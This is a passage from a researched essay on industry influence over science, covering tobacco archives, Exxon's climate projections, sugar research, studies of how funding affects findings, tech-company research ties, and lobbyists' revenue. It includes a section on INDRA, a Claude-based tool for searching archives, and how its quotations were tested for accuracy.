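In 1970 Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a laboratory in Germany, to study the effects of smoke on animals. Ragnar Rylander, a professor in Sweden, coordinated the work and sent the results to executives in the United States, who decided whether to publish them. The laboratory found evidence that smoke from the tip of a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. That finding stayed unpublished, while a study suggesting a link between green tea and lung cancer was published. A commission at the University of Geneva later concluded that Rylander had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry while appearing to be an independent scientist.

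INBIFO is a real case of biased production, but Weatherall and colleagues assume that independent scientists run the same trials. Few outsiders had the equipment to expose animals to smoke for long periods. The companies could therefore keep an advantage for longer by withholding this work, and for a time they also knew something health officials did not.

The tobacco industry hid its lawyers' role in a published study of passive smoking in Japan. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama had reported more lung cancer among people exposed to other people's smoke. The companies wanted to show that he had misclassified some smokers as non-smokers. According to Bero, they paid for a new study of Japanese couples, managed by Covington and Burling, a law firm working for the industry. The companies considered using the Center for Indoor Air Research as "a cover" for the payments but eventually paid directly. An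 industry consultant published the results in 1995 as the only author. He acknowledged money from tobacco companies but did not mention the lawyers' role. Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and did not know about the paper. When he analysed all of the data, he reached a different conclusion.

### People who leaked, and people who kept quiet

Before the courts opened the archives, the public knew about the companies' internal research mainly from a few individuals. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In 1994 someone anonymously mailed copies to Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF. Glantz and his colleagues analysed them, together with papers from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco, in *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). They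 concluded that the two companies had recognised more than 30 years earlier that nicotine is addictive, which the Surgeon General did not say until 1988.

Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, spoke to lawyers and journalists in 1995 despite a confidentiality agreement, and the company sued him. In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele had found at Philip Morris that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped them from publishing and closed their laboratory in 1984. Their confidentiality agreements kept them quiet for about ten years, until the company released them to testify to Congress.

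Nobody knows how many other people could have spoken but did not. One clue comes from the College of Tobacco Knowledge, a series of sixteen conferences that the Tobacco Institute held between 1975 and 1988 to train the industry's spokespeople and allies. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, describe the conferences using the industry's files. Hundreds of people attended, including lawyers, wholesalers and visitors from foreign tobacco companies. The organiser, Walker Merryman, told one class that "when you leave here, let it stay here". But attendees mostly heard the industry's public position, so they had less to reveal than a chemist or a company lawyer did.

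The people who knew the real secrets worked in laboratories, legal departments and joint industry committees. There must have been at least dozens of them over forty years, but only a handful spoke out. Confidentiality agreements, loyalty and fear for their careers were evidently enough to keep nearly everyone else silent for a long time. The few who did speak mattered a great deal because their documents helped lawyers demand the rest. If software had done some of the reading, drafting and selecting of studies, fewer people would have had the chance to copy a file.

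### What the court decided

The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury and issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages in August 2006. She found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers in most of the areas the government had alleged, and that they had falsely denied and minimised the health effects of smoking for decades. She also described how executives and lawyers jointly directed research through the Council's special projects and through accounts the lawyers controlled.

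The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2009) upheld Kessler's finding that the companies had deceived consumers through a pattern of mail and wire fraud. The companies objected to her finding that they had intended to deceive. In a passage quoted in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, the court answered that Kessler had relied on evidence of what the companies knew, as well as on the scientific consensus. It added that a partly true statement can still be fraud if its author means it to mislead. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

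These findings deserve more weight than one historian's reading of the same papers, because the companies' lawyers had years to contest them. But federal fraud law required the government to prove a scheme and an intent to deceive, not that anyone believed the companies, and the case was not about influence on legislation. Kessler's opinion is therefore very strong evidence of the companies' knowledge and intent, but it does not show how much the deception affected any law.

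The companies lost little money. During the trial, an appeals court had barred the government from recovering past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler felt this limited what she could do. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Timeline*, they reached shops only in 2023, after long disputes over how to display them.

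### Exxon's climate projections

Researchers have far fewer internal documents from oil companies, but some contain checkable forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) covers 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by scientists at Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. It identifies 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for twelve of them, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

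Supran and colleagues converted the graphs to numbers and compared them with observed temperatures up to 2019. They first compared the projected and observed rates of warming. A scientist with a good climate model can fail this test by misjudging how much fuel people will burn, so the researchers also compared how much warming came with a given increase in the heating effect of greenhouse gases. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero.

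Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, so Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table only once. By that count, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The share judged accurate ranges from 63% to 83%, depending on the test and how the projections are counted.

They also calculated skill scores, which compare a forecast's error with the error of assuming that temperatures will not change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no change scores zero. For example, if temperatures rise steadily by 0.20°C a decade, a forecast of 0.15°C a decade scores 75%.

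| Projections | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming for a given greenhouse effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 reported by company scientists | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 that they modelled themselves | 72% | 75% |
| 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |
| James Hansen's three scenarios, shown to Congress in 1988 | 38% to 66% | 28% to 81% |

The accuracy test is somewhat lenient, since a forecast with wide error bars passes more easily. It also relies on hindsight, and a forecast's accuracy in 2019 does not show that the company's scientists had good reason to trust it in 1982. The uncertainty they saw at the time is better evidence of what they knew. It was about ±21% for their projections as a group, close to the ±16% for independent scientists, and small enough to rule out zero warming from burning fossil fuels.

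ExxonMobil's public statements differed from its scientists' findings. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. Company scientists had estimated between 1979 and 1985 that the human effect would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew what the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would be compared with 450, because "the models simply are not that good". A 1982 Exxon projection implied that the world would be 1.3°C warmer at the higher level.

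Exxon's managers were probably not simply ignorant of what the company's scientists had found. The 1982 projection was in a briefing that circulated widely among them, and an internal memo of 1988 recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The managers did not necessarily believe the projection, since a chief executive may honestly distrust a model.

Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists. If so, Exxon did not have the advantage over the government that DuPont had over the EPA. Five of the twelve documents with projections were published papers, which any official could read. Exxon's advantage was mostly over people who could not judge climate models for themselves, such as voters, shareholders and many legislators. Exxon, which had its own climate scientists, told them the models were unreliable.

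### The 1998 plan and ExxonMobil's reply

In April 1998 a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan to influence public views of climate science. The group included people from Exxon, Chevron and several conservative policy organisations. They proposed to recruit and train scientists to speak to the media, and to supply material to schools and Congress. They defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. The plan leaked within weeks, and the Institute's representative told the New York Times that it was very tentative and that nobody had yet asked executives to pay for it.

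The plan is good evidence of what its writers wanted, but it is not a record of what the industry did. Exxon's own messages fit the plan, and some predate it. Akselrad and Proctor found an article headed "Facts Belie Greenhouse Scare" in the September 1992 issue of the company's employee newsletter. In 1998 and 1999 the newsletter ran such articles every few months. An employee who relied on it would have had nothing to leak, because they would have known less about climate change than a reader of the company's scientific papers.

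ExxonMobil has replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It criticised an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes for combining Exxon's research with advertisements by Mobil, which was a separate company until 1999. The criticism is fair for Mobil's advertisements of the 1990s, but it does not apply to what Raymond wrote or to what the merged company published for more than ten years after the merger.

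The company also points to a 2019 New York trial in which a judge found that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors. That case concerned how the company had accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and the judge wrote that he did not mean to absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The ruling therefore has little bearing on the evidence about the projections.

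### What company archives leave out

Most archives of internal company documents exist because of lawsuits. Bero notes that researchers don't have this kind of insight into most industries. Tobacco companies may look worse than others partly because they lost more lawsuits. Supran and colleagues studied ExxonMobil partly because it had the largest public collection of projections by a single company, and they cannot say whether a typical oil company knew as much.

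Even a company that loses in court does not hand over everything. Brown & Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports so that legal privilege would protect the reports. Some papers disappeared, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers violated the court's order to preserve documents. The court fined the company $2.75 million and barred the eleven from testifying. Judge Kessler's order to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits ended in 2021, after 15 years. R. J. Reynolds's document website then almost stopped growing, and it gained no documents in 2023 or 2024.

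Memo writers may also have had future lawsuits in mind. Changes to court rules in 1970 allowed plaintiffs to demand more documents, and Akselrad and Proctor report that cigarette companies then required guarded language in internal papers. Industry lawyers ran seminars on "caution in writing". A 1985 memo stating that smoking is for adults only could therefore have been written to impress a jury. Writers who expected a hostile reader had good reason to leave out admissions, so the admissions that remain are more credible than the denials.

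Statements by company staff are better evidence of what tobacco companies believed than their lawyers' efforts to steer scientists away from certain research. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Glantz and colleagues also point to the lawyers' efforts, arguing that a company that truly doubted that smoking was harmful would not have feared the results. But a cautious lawyer might want to avoid such studies even if the product were safe, since a chance result can still impress a jury.

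The researchers have interests too. Proctor testifies as an expert for people who sue cigarette companies, and Supran and Oreskes have advised on climate lawsuits. They disclose this, and anyone can check their quotations, but it is harder to check which documents they left out.

### The dispute over sugar

Historians disagree most about how to read the sugar industry's documents. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) draws on letters from university archives. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, agreed to pay Harvard nutrition scientists for a review of research on diet and heart disease. It eventually paid $6,500, or about $49,000 in 2016 dollars. John Hickson, a Foundation executive, set the review's aim, suggested articles and saw drafts. After reading the last draft, he wrote that it was "quite what we had in mind".

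The review appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1967 without mentioning the Foundation's funding. The scientists criticized the studies that implicated sugar and were more forgiving of those that implicated fat. They concluded that cutting fat and cholesterol was the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease. Kearns and colleagues argue that the industry sponsored the review to cast doubt on the dangers of sugar, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the Foundation wrote or changed the text.

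Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argue in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that this reading applies today's standards to the 1960s. Food companies commonly paid for nutrition research then, and journals did not expect authors to disclose the funding. The Harvard scientists already believed, with respectable evidence, that fat was the main problem. On this account, the Foundation paid them for an opinion they would have given anyway.

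This is a good answer to the claim that the Foundation bought the scientists' opinion, but a weak answer to the charge of industrial selection, which works by paying people who already agree. Even if the scientists were sincere, the Foundation could have obtained a prominent review that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The letters do not settle this, because they do not show whether the scientists would have written the review without the money.

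The review's effect is also unclear. In 1977 a Senate committee advised Americans to eat less fat and much less sugar. Mark Hegsted, who co-wrote the review, helped to prepare that advice, so if the sugar industry had captured him, it gained little.

An earlier study on tooth decay by Kearns and colleagues, from 2015, makes a better case for influence. They compared a report the sugar industry had submitted to the National Institute of Dental Research with the Institute's first call for research proposals in 1971. The call incorporated 78% of the industry's report and left out research that could have harmed sugar companies. Because the evidence includes a government document as well as the industry's files, we can see what officials did with the information. Even so, the Institute may have wanted the same research for its own reasons.

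### Did the campaigns change opinion or delay laws?

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought that smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from about 40% in 1954 to about 70% in 1969. The tobacco campaign did not stop people from learning about the danger, but it may have slowed them down. To measure any delay, one would want to compare the United States with a similar country where the industry ran no campaign. Such a country is hard to find because the companies organised in most of their large markets. Kessler's opinion describes joint industry bodies in Britain and several international ones.

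Other forces slowed tobacco laws too. Nicotine is addictive, so many voters did not want restrictions even when they accepted the science. Tobacco-growing states had senior members in Congress, governments collected cigarette taxes, and newspapers depended on cigarette advertising. Historians cannot easily separate the effect of the doubt that tobacco companies spread from the effects of these other forces, especially because the companies also paid for lobbyists and campaigns.

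The evidence is better for single decisions. In 1992 the EPA released a report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans. Bero judges that the volume of industry comments probably delayed the report. Wagner's theory of information capture would predict such a delay, although the agency still reached the conclusion that the industry opposed. Some of the criticisms were valid, and the agency improved the report in response. In 1998 the tobacco companies persuaded a court to reject the report on procedural grounds.

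Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion*, come closer to directly testing whether industry campaigns change public opinion. They surveyed Americans before and after a few months in which the White House argued for action on climate change and industry groups ran advertisements against the Kyoto treaty. Average opinion hardly moved, largely because strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view while strong Republicans moved away from it. The study cannot separate the effect of the advertisements from that of everything else people heard in those months, but it suggests that doubt can divide the public without changing the average. That division may be enough to block a law that needs votes from both parties.

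In July 1997, in its main vote on Kyoto, the Senate resolved by 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The Petroleum Institute's group drafted its plan nine months later, so the plan could not have influenced the vote. Industry groups had already been campaigning for years, but they had stressed costs and fairness as well as scientific doubt. Senators from coal and manufacturing states needed little persuasion about costs.

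In 2001, after President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, State Department officials prepared notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. According to the notes, he did so partly because of the group's input. Officials often flatter their visitors, and the notes do not show whether the input was about science or money. Still, company archives usually lack this kind of evidence from the government's side. Overall, the archives make it plausible that manufactured doubt delayed some laws, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how long.

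### Searching the archives with a language model

Even a fast reader would need thousands of years to read UCSF's 150 million pages. Akselrad and Proctor built INDRA to make these and several smaller collections searchable with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Users can ask a question in ordinary language, and INDRA looks for documents that match its meaning, so a search for a chemical "migrating" out of plastic can find a memo that uses the word "leaching". They can also search for exact words, which works better for code words such as "YAS", the tobacco industry's abbreviation for young adult smokers. A third tool lists every use of a phrase with the words around it, so a historian can look for "please destroy" across a whole archive. This tool does not use the language model, so its counts are exact for the text that the scanning software has recognised.

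The main safeguard is that the model works only from documents the user has selected and cannot search the internet. It must cite a source for every factual claim and report when the documents contain no answer. It marks statements that go beyond the documents, whether they are interpretations or rely on its general knowledge. A separate program, which is not a language model, checks each quotation against the original text before the user sees it.

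Akselrad and Proctor tested INDRA against Claude Sonnet 5 without these safeguards, giving both the same documents. INDRA invented none of its 3,643 quotations, while the bare model invented a handful. The difference in attribution was larger. The bare model credited genuine quotations to the wrong document 5.1% of the time with a small set of documents and 9.2% with a large one, compared with 0.5% and 0.6% for INDRA. These tests show that INDRA's quotations are reliable, but they do not measure whether its interpretations are right or how often it overlooks an important document.

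INDRA can search everything, but in one session the model can read only about as much text as five scholarly books contain. A search for the College of Tobacco Knowledge found 2,936 documents. Akselrad and Proctor removed duplicates, the longest files and later material, which left 430 that would fit. Users can work through the rest in further sessions, and a team of agents can divide up a large set, but the choice of search terms still affects what they find. The model may answer the same question differently each time, and the wording of early questions can influence its later answers.

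Akselrad and Proctor also warn that the model takes documents at face value. It may accept a memo's claim that smoking is "an adult custom only", although the memo's author may have written it with a future jury in mind. In their oil example, the model was given extracts from Exxon's employee magazines and reported that the company took climate change seriously as a physical phenomenon and had modelled it. They consider this naive, since Exxon was campaigning against the scientific consensus. But Supran and colleagues found that Exxon's scientists did take climate change seriously and modelled it rather well. The model's answer was roughly true of Exxon's research but misleading about its public campaign, and a user would need other documents to tell the two apart.

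## Comparisons of industry-funded and independent research

Courts have opened the files of only a few industries, but most published clinical trials include a statement of who paid for them. Researchers can use these statements to compare what sponsored and independent scientists conclude about the same question, without seeing internal company documents. They call a measured difference between the two groups' conclusions a funding effect.

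To compare industry-funded and independent research, researchers collect the studies published on a single question over a set period. Assessors who do not know who wrote or paid for a study then classify its conclusion as favourable or unfavourable to the industry, because someone who knows that a cigarette company paid for an article may read a neutral sentence as favourable. The researchers record the funding separately and score each study's quality to check whether one group did worse science. Finally, they compare how often each group reached a favourable conclusion.

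These comparisons report their results as either a risk ratio or an odds ratio, and the two can differ widely for the same data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that industry funded alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that it funded jointly with others (80%). The risk ratio is 92% divided by 80%, or 1.15. The odds ratio is the odds of 279 to 24 divided by the odds of 85 to 21, or 2.9.

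### Tobacco, medicine and food

The largest funding effect on record is in tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine of them concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and 29 of those were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Once Barnes and Bero controlled for these ties, an article's quality, topic, year and peer review status did not predict its conclusion.

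Medicine has far more data. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that each compared sponsored and independent studies of drugs or medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

For food, Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, screened 775 reports and found only 12 that made a suitable comparison. Eight of these, covering 340 studies, compared conclusions. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, worked from the original articles instead, classifying the conclusions of 500 studies of meat and health before looking up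 the researchers' ties to the meat industry.

| Studies compared | What counts as favourable | Ratio, sponsored to independent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of passive smoking | Concludes there is no harm | 88.4 (odds) | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Drugs and devices | Results on whether the product works | 1.27 (risk) | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Drugs and devices | Overall conclusions | 1.34 (risk) | 1.19 to 1.51 |
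| Drugs and devices | Results on harms | 1.37 (risk) | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Nutrition | Overall conclusions | 1.31 (risk) | 0.99 to 1.72 |
| Meat and health | Overall conclusions | 16.4 (odds) | 7.5 to 35.8 |

The intervals for drug harms and for nutrition in general include 1, which means no difference, so neither result is statistically significant. The nutrition estimate is almost the same as the one for conclusions about drugs, but it is less certain. Chartres and colleagues say their findings suggest a funding effect but do not establish one. Cochrane describes the sponsored and independent results on harms as similar, but its estimate comes from only four papers, and the interval is wide enough to include a large difference in either direction.

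Sponsored drug and device studies did about as well as independent ones on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding. But their conclusions matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Part of the effect of sponsorship therefore seems to come from how authors describe their results, which a checklist of methods will not detect.

In Teimouri and colleagues' raw counts, 54 of the 78 studies with declared industry ties reached conclusions favourable to meat (69%), compared with 28 of the 323 without ties (9%). Studies with ties were therefore about eight times as likely to favour meat. The paper describes them as 16 times more likely, but that figure refers to odds. In another 99 studies the ties were unclear, and 23% of these were favourable.

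The meat comparison adjusts for study quality and design but not for the health outcome each study examined. A study of whether beef supplies enough iron will probably favour beef, while a study of beef and bowel cancer probably will not, and both can be right. Some of the difference between industry-funded and independent findings may therefore come from the questions the meat industry funds.

The tobacco study has a different weakness. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they had taken part in industry-sponsored activities. That would include a scientist who already doubted the danger and then accepted an invitation to an industry conference. Lisa Bero also co-wrote three of the four comparisons, so the comparisons are not fully independent checks on one another.

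### Do sponsors simply fund better or different studies?

The main objection to this research is that a company can get favourable results honestly. It knows its own products and has little reason to spend millions testing one it expects to fail. Adjusting for trial quality does not answer this objection, because two equally good trials may test different drugs, or the same drug at different doses.

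*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with its competitor Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

The calculation accounts for differences between groups of patients by comparing each drug with the other treatment in the same trial. In trials involving the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against a placebo is the difference between these gaps, 14 points.

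Oostrom found that across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage was about 49% larger when its maker sponsored the trial. Companies also tested more effective drugs and compared them with weaker ones, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials mixes these choices with the effect of sponsorship itself. The 49% figure comes mainly from antidepressants, because there were too few antipsychotic trials to show an effect on their own.

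Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from companies not publishing some trials, which is biased production. Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials that researchers registered in advance between 2006 and 2010. When she assumed that the missing trials resembled the 77 unpublished ones whose results she could find, the effect shrank by about half or about 90%, depending on how many trials she assumed were missing. These estimates are rough, but the effect was also smaller after leading medical journals began requiring advance registration in 2005. That supports her explanation, although other rules on reporting trials changed around the same time.

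The objection holds for statins, which lower cholesterol. The gap that earlier researchers had seen between sponsored and independent trials reflected real differences between the drugs. *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) used a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has tested directly against each other. Once the analysis accounted for the statin and dose used in each trial, the average change in cholesterol differed between sponsored and independent trials by only 1.77 mg/dL (interval −11.12 to 7.66). Sponsors may have less room to influence cholesterol results, which are measured in a laboratory, than depression results, which depend on psychiatrists' observations of patients.

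Animal experiments on statins point the other way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the independent work. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want an accurate answer. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. In surgery, five of the eleven earlier studies listed in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not.

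Another way to answer the objection is to follow one article through its drafts. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of a review funded by Philip Morris with the published version, and examines company executives' comments on the first draft. That draft treated smoke in the home after birth as a separate risk for infants. After the executives commented, the author questioned that risk and put more weight on smoking during pregnancy. The objection about different studies does not apply here because the author and the evidence stayed the same. But this method requires internal documents, and it covers only one article, while Oostrom's covers hundreds of trials.

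### Choosing which questions get studied

Comparing industry-funded and independent studies of the same question cannot detect a sponsor's influence over which questions scientists ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "distraction" research, in which a company funds sound work on other causes of a harm its product contributes to. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on inactivity and obesity, fossil fuel companies have sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, and gun lobbies have emphasised mental health as the cause of gun violence. Tobacco lawyers paid for studies of heredity and stress for the same purpose.

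Suppose scientists have published 50 studies on diet and obesity and 50 on exercise and obesity. If a soft drink company pays for 100 more on exercise, diet falls from half of the literature to a quarter. Every study may be correct, and comparing studies within either topic would show no funding effect. But an official who skims the literature will think exercise matters more than they would have without the company's studies. To detect this effect, researchers have to count the studies on each topic as well as compare their conclusions.

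*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), by the sociologist Justin Farrell, compares organisations opposed to climate action that had corporate funding with those that did not. Farrell used software to identify themes in 40,785 texts that 164 of these organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. The organisations with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising texts. They also wrote about different themes from the others, and their themes changed differently over time.

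The correlation does not show that the money changed what anyone wrote. Companies may have picked organisations that already said what the companies wanted, as in industrial selection. Funded groups may also have had more staff and closer contact with one another, which could explain why they wrote about the same things. It would help to know whether an organisation's themes changed after its first grant. Even then, Farrell's data would not show whether legislators read what the organisations wrote.

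### Social media research

Scientists who study social media depend on the companies for data as well as money. Researchers can recruit smokers to study whether cigarettes cause cancer, but only Meta can run an experiment across the whole of Facebook. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, who had earlier written about distraction, measured how common industry ties are in this field. Their paper, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a tie if, within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure, any author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from one of them, or published with its employees.

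By this count, 49% of the articles had ties to companies, but only 20% mentioned any. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Most authors had none, and a tenth of all authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. This makes an ordinary funding effect hard to measure, because few of the most prolific researchers are independent enough to serve as a comparison.

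Industry ties were also more common than expected in articles on how users share misinformation, and less common than expected in articles on how platforms and networks behave. Companies could produce this pattern by directing attention towards users and away from their products, but it could also arise because scientists who want to run experiments on users have to work with a company to do so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether industry ties change what scientists study or companies choose scientists who already share their priorities. They also did not compare the findings of industry-tied and independent articles on the same topic.

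The researchers also estimate that about 80% of the articles had an industry tie among the authors, editors or reviewers. That figure is less reliable than the 49%, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who allowed the journals to name them. A tie is also a weak sign of influence, since an article on Twitter would count if one of its authors had published with a Microsoft employee three years earlier. But the researchers may have missed some ties, because they could find only those that left a public trace. Only 14% of the years of company funding listed on editors' CVs appeared in the public data they had used for authors. Outsiders cannot check the coding, because the researchers have withheld their data to protect the people in it. They disclose some links of their own, including Microsoft funding for a research centre that two of them belong to.

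### AI researchers

Industry ties are at least as common among academics who work on AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a survey by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, found that a large majority of the computer science professors it covered had at some point worked for a large technology company or received funding or an award from one (cited in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). That is a loose measure, since one small award many years ago would count. The companies also do much of the research themselves. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

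Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can delay rules that would produce that evidence. They cite a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of its seventeen authors held company positions that the article did not disclose. They included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI firms. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies.

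A policymaker would have wanted to know about these positions, but they do not show that the companies shaped the argument. Twelve authors had no such undisclosed position, and the article also called for evaluations and incident reporting, which would give regulators more information. No one appears to have run a blind comparison of what industry-funded and independent academics conclude about AI risks, so the size of any funding effect in this field is unknown.

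### Findings that technology companies withheld

Technology companies also learn about harm in the ordinary course of business, because their products record what users do. Their researchers generally sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. As with the tobacco industry, outsiders have learned about unpublished research mainly from people who took internal documents when they left.

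Meta is the best-documented case. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal research on Instagram's harm to some teenagers' mental health. The company replied that the press had mischaracterised the research, and that many teenagers had said Instagram helped them when they were struggling. In 2025, four current and former employees gave Congress documents about children who used Meta's virtual reality headsets. They alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta said any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

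Privacy law restricts what companies may keep about children, so Meta's explanation could be true of some deletions. It does not explain the leaked research on teenagers, which the company kept but did not publish. The alleged legal advice matters more for regulators, because data that nobody collects cannot leak or come out in a lawsuit.

Meta publishes some of its research, including studies suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write in their 2025 article that they know of no published Meta study of a failed measure against hate speech, although the company has presumably tried some. They also found that Meta used different statistical standards for benefits and harms. A company study of well-being counted a benefit as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. Meta's joint studies with academics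 on the 2020 election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of outcomes examined. One of them found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. After the correction, the figure to compare with the 10% limit was 7.6%, so the result failed the stricter test but would have passed the looser one. The stricter test is better practice, but Meta did not also apply it to the benefits.

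The evidence in the dispute over OpenAI's economic research is weaker. In December 2025 the magazine WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. At least two members of its economics team had left, and one had warned colleagues in a parting message that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company. A senior executive told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, and a spokesperson said that the team's work was rigorous and covered both disruption and benefits. WIRED's account describes how staff saw the company's decisions, but it does not include a suppressed paper to compare with what OpenAI published.

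## Lobbying records: access, connections and regulatory capture

When a senator's aide becomes a lobbyist, clients may pay for the aide's knowledge of a subject such as health law, or for the aide's connection to the senator. If they mostly pay for expertise, lobbying is largely a market in information and anyone with better analysis should be able to compete, but if they pay for connections, good analysis may have little effect unless the right person delivers it. Lobbyists tend to say they sell expertise, and economists have used lobbying reports to test that claim.

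### When a senator leaves office

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists lost a connection but knew as much as before about subjects such as tax law. Their revenue fell immediately by 24% and stayed lower. An earlier account of the research, *"Revolving door" lobbyists* (2010), put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice.

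Former aides' lobbying revenue dropped sharply when their senator left office. If weak politicians had hired weak staff and both had declined together, revenue should have slid in the years before the exit. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes the working paper, which found the same sharp drop among former aides to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly. The loss was larger when the senator had been more senior. An earlier draft of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found that former House aides lost revenue in a similar way only if the member they had worked for was important.

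The comparison does not completely separate knowledge from personal connections. A former aide also knows how the senator thinks and which voters the senator worries about, and this knowledge and the friendship both lose their value when the senator leaves office. The study measures what clients paid, not what they got. Draca (2012), in *The revolving door*, says that he and his colleagues have no direct evidence that clients get a return, though he thinks clients must believe they do.

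### Following the politician or the topic

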